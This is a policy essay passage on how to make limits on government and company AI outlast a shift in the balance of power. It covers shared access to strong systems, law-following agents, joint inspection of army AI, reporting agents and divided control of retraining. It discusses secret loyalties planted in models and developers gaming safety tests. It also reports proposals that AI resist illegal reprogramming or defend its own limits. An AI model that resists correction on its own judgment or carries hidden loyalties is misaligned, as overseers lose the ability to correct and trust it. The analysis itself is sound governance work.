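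An agreement that protects people needs a different design, because those people usually don't take part in negotiating it. The European Convention on Human Rights therefore lets individuals bring complaints against their own state. The closest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the United States signed under Biden. It commits governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it lets them exempt activities that protect national security, and it creates no international court where individuals could bring complaints.

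## Can protections agreed under a balance of power outlast it?

At least one constitutional bargain has outlasted the balance of power behind it. In 1787, the small American states could still refuse to join the new union, and a Delaware delegate hinted that they might look for foreign allies instead. Partly for that reason, the Constitution gave every state two senators. In 1790, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has almost 70 times as many as Wyoming, but Wyoming still has two senators, even though it could hardly threaten the other states by leaving.

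The bargain has lasted because it gives the small states a continuing share of power, which they can use to defend it. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. This requirement also makes the rule almost impossible to change, although many Americans now consider it unfair. The same article of the Constitution protected a worse rule by barring, until 1808, any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people.

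People who want limits on AI to last have two broad strategies. They can try to preserve the balance of power by sharing strong AI systems, or they can build limits into the systems and hope the limits still work once one side is far ahead.

### Sharing the strongest systems

If one group controls AI far more capable than anyone else's, everyone else keeps their civil liberties only as long as that group allows. If courts, legislatures, rival companies and citizens' groups had comparable systems, they could use them to detect and resist abuses. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and want many parties to keep their access to the best AI. According to Qureshi, Hadshar would like several branches of government to have the best systems. *The Digital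 Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens need not depend entirely on companies.

If a court uses an AI model on a company's servers, the company can cut off its access, perhaps on the government's orders. A copy on the court's own computers is safer but soon becomes outdated. A law could require developers to hand over each new model before using it to build the next one. If a developer then withheld a model, other bodies would have a warning while their own systems were still nearly as good.

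Computing power matters as well. An executive running a million copies of a model would have far more power than a legislature running a thousand copies of the same model. States would face this problem too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could give one state permanent use of another's model, but a state with more chips could still do more with it.

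Buying from several suppliers is a more limited form of sharing. If three developers each supply a third of an army's AI, a secret loyalty planted by one of them affects only that third. But a head of state can ask all three for the same personal loyalty. Competition can also help a buyer escape a supplier's limits, as when the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

The main objection to wide access is misuse. A model that helps a citizens' group investigate the government might also help a terrorist group make a weapon. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which concerns US defence, considers civil defence, safeguards on models and stronger measures against the spread of weapons, but finds no satisfactory response to the threat from "extreme democratization" of AI. It concludes that keeping people from the insights AI offers currently seems impossible.

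Having more organisations with strong systems can make a seizure of power less likely but a disaster more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power, and that a seizure requires control of most of the organisations. Each also has a 1% chance of letting its system leak to someone who causes a disaster. With one organisation, the chance of a seizure is 10% and the chance of a disaster is 1%. With five, the chance of a seizure falls to 0.9% and the chance of a disaster rises to 4.9%. With 21, a seizure is almost impossible, but the chance of a disaster is 19%.

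On these numbers, five organisations are safer overall than one or 21. But this assumes the organisations fail independently. If one president appoints the heads of all five, the risk of a seizure could return to 10% while the risk of a leak stays near 5%, which would be worse than having a single organisation.

Some proposals for preventing misuse would reduce the number of organisations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a joint project, led by the United States and its allies, that would get the most advanced chips first. It concedes that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the outcome also depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.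 That seems right, even for the middle option. Five organisations could restrain one another and ignore everyone else, like the junta that expelled its weakest member, so at least some of them should answer to people outside the group.

### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for building limits into government AI. It describes a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. Now suppose that an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. In states where the government itself is immune, the prisoner would get nothing, because the agent isn't a "person" he can sue and the medical staff believed the note.

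That is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test agents before deployment. The law could put duties on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. Government agents could also refuse to deal with agents that had not passed the test, and special chips could block those agents from running. Few participants at a 2025 workshop on law-following AI disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, according to its proceedings, whose lead authors were O'Keefe and Christoph Winter.

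Legislatures would write most of the rules, because the AI agents would follow ordinary law. This would give the rules more democratic legitimacy than a company's own list of values. But someone still has to choose which laws the agents must follow and how to interpret them. An agent that relies on its own interpretation might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict what a court would decide, disregarding the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could lawfully refuse an interpretation issued by the president.

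Whoever interprets the law for law-following AI agents would have unusual power. If a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every such agent in the country, politicians would have a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

Verification is hard too. According to the workshop proceedings, test questions can leak into the data used to train later models, and developers can game tests in other ways. A developer can also retrain an agent after it passes, so a certificate should cover only the version tested, and each successor would need a new one.

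Existing laws also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer who recognises a few faces at a rally learns little, but an AI system that recognises every face at every rally can map the whole opposition. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues also note that if AI agents enforce every rule to the letter, rules that officials rarely enforce could have effects that legislators never intended.

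I think the most serious limit is that a government can abuse its opponents legally. Agents that always followed the law would have enforced the Sedition Act against Jefferson's supporters and helped Louis XIV carry out his revocation of the Edict of Nantes. They could protect a defeated party from an illegal audit, but not from a majority large enough to change the law or the constitution.

### Armies that rivals can inspect

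In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed what would have to replace human soldiers' willingness to refuse to join a coup. Like Przeworski, he thinks factions follow democratic rules because they expect to do better by following them.

Shulman wants rival factions to audit military and police AI together, test how it would behave in a crisis, and approve its motives by a large supermajority. Changing those motives would also need broad support. He compares this with the US Federal Election Commission, which includes representatives of both parties because a referee from one party would not be credible.

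Each faction would have to bring its own experts, who could check the system without relying on the government's word. Shulman similarly argues that if computer scientists on the left and the right examine an AI adviser separately and get the same answer, people who can't check the work themselves have good reason to trust that answer. The factions' experts would still need methods that can find a well-hidden loyalty. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that researchers develop such methods, and suggests requiring several independent authorisations for extreme military actions.

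The Federal Election Commission also shows how a government can weaken joint control without abolishing it. The commission has six seats and needs four members to do most of its work. It lost that quorum in 2025, after President Trump dismissed a Democratic member and two Republicans left. If a joint body had to approve each new version of an army's AI, empty seats might block every update, and the government would then have a plausible excuse to update the AI without the body's approval.

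Shulman also raises the problem of a crisis in which institutions disagree. In some Latin American countries, the president and the congress have each claimed to be in the right, the supreme court has taken a side or split, and the army has decided who won. An AI army would need a rule for such cases. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that it stay out of constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. This works only if the country still has enough human soldiers and nobody can create a crisis just to get the AI army out of the way.

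Refusing illegal orders isn't enough if someone can retrain the system to accept them. Shulman therefore thinks the AI should also resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Any successor system would have to pass the same joint inspection. Otherwise, the government could leave the old army's limits in place and build another army without them.

### Agents that report a power grab

Davidson proposes that AI systems help maintain the balance of power while doing their ordinary jobs. On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he described systems that follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. These checks would already be in place by the time AI progress became very fast.

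In a company, executives would write some of the rules, so obeying company rules protects against those executives only if somebody else must approve changes. The reports also have to reach people who don't all answer to the same person. A report about a chief executive's plot is useless if only the chief executive receives it, but sending it to the board, a regulator and legislators from both parties as well makes it much harder to suppress.

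False alarms could make the reports easy to ignore. If a company ran a million agents and each sent a mistaken report once every 10,000 days, the recipients would get 100 false reports a day. They would probably use other AI systems to sort the reports, and a plotter would then need to corrupt only the sorting system.

Davidson's proposal may handle successor models better than occasional inspections do, because AI agents would do much of the building. If they were told to give the next model a hidden loyalty, they could report the instruction before the model was finished. But an executive could prevent the report by retraining those agents first or assigning the work to others, so someone outside the company would have to check the agents and their replacements.

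### Promises that machines can keep

AI agents might also let rivals make promises they could not make before. If a party's promise is already built into how the government's agents work, it matters less if the party later changes its mind. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments, which hold whatever others do, from conditional ones, which depend on what others do. Only a conditional commitment can solve a prisoner's dilemma.

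In Salib and Goldstein's example, if people promise never to attack an AI system, it still does best by attacking them, because it gets 5,000 rather than 3,000. If people credibly promise to hold back only if the AI system does too, it gets 3,000 for peace and 1,000 for a fight, so it holds back.

Two parties could make a similar promise to cover a handover of power. The government would accept law-following agents if the opposition agreed in advance to keep them. If neither party could later remove the agents on its own, the government would not have to rely on its successor to honor the deal.

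But the same technology can make threats more believable. A ruler could announce that automated police will fire on any crowd that crosses a line, and protesters could no longer hope the police would hesitate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats and extortion among the risks of commitment, along with rigid and mistaken commitments. The research it suggests includes limiting how firmly AI agents can commit and keeping humans involved.

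A mistake in a permanent rule could remain after everyone who made it has died. If Americans had made their 1790 voting rules permanent, mostly white men who owned property would still be the ones voting. A permanent rule for AI police could similarly protect citizens but not foreign residents, or define a coup in a way that blocks a lawful impeachment. Nobody could then correct the AI police, even if the mistake was harming people.

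### Who may change the limits?

Whoever can correct a faulty system may also be able to remove its limits. Dividing this power among several parties reduces the problem. Suppose five independent bodies must vote on any retraining. Each has a 90% chance of approving a good correction and a 20% chance of approving an abusive change.

| Approvals needed | Good correction passes | Abusive change passes |
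|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 90% | 20% |
| Three of five | 99% | 6% |
| Four of five | 92% | 0.7% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from four of five bodies blocks more abuses and allows more good corrections than letting one body decide, so a rule can be fairly hard to abuse and still possible to fix. Requiring all five to approve blocks almost every abuse but also two in five good corrections.

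This protection depends on the five bodies staying independent. If the government gains control of two of them, the chance that an abusive change gets four approvals rises from 0.7% to about 10%. If it controls three, the chance is 36%, higher than if one independent body decided alone. Divided control can therefore survive a moderate shift in power but not a complete one.

An AI system that defended its own limits might keep them even after a complete shift in power, because it would not need human rivals to enforce them. But people would depend on the system's judgement about which changes were legal, and if it was wrong, it might resist a repair that everyone wanted. A safer version could, when it suspected illegal retraining, stop work and alert several institutions without fighting or deceiving anyone. That would give courts and legislators time to act, but it wouldn't help if they were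 too weak to do so.

Courts may also come to rely on the systems they are supposed to judge. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects advanced AI agents to be subject to law, to use contracts and courts, and eventually to write, interpret and enforce law. AI agents can already draft legislation and produce texts much like judicial opinions. If a judge asks one copy of a model whether the retraining of another copy is lawful, the model is in effect helping to decide its own limits. Kolt thinks humans and AI agents may reshape the law together. If they do, following the law would restrain AI systems less and less, unless people kept the final say over changes to it.

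### What has to come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes extremely fast. A likely winner has less reason to sign as its lead grows. Ordinary politics may also be too slow. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would contain as much change as 40 years do now. Shulman suggests that countries might need more frequent elections, but in the United States this would take a constitutional amendment.

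Most of the measures would also need work long after everyone had agreed to them.

| Measure | Before the balance tips | For as long as it is to last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI for courts and legislatures | Fund their own computers and give them a legal right to new models | Developers supply each new model, and budgets keep up |
| Law-following agents | Choose the laws, the tests and the judges | Independent testers check every new version |
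| Joint inspection of army and police AI | Rival parties approve the system's motives and gain access | Each party keeps its own experts and its power to refuse |
| Reports of suspicious activity | Name recipients who don't answer to one another | Recipients investigate, and nobody can filter the reports alone |
| Divided control of retraining | Give the power to several independent bodies | No faction gains control of too many of them |

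Publishing a model so that anyone can download it comes closest to an exception. Nobody can take back all the copies, so this form of sharing needs no further enforcement. But it is also the form most open to misuse, and it preserves the balance of power only until much better private models appear.

People may not notice when the balance tips, so a date or a level of AI capability would be a poor deadline for the other protections. It would be safer to require them before AI replaces people in certain jobs. A legislature could forbid the army to replace a unit of human soldiers until rival parties had inspected its AI replacement, and the same rule could apply to police, tax officials and the engineers who train new models. While people still do those jobs, they can refuse an illegal order, and a government that wants to replace them has a reason to accept the inspection.
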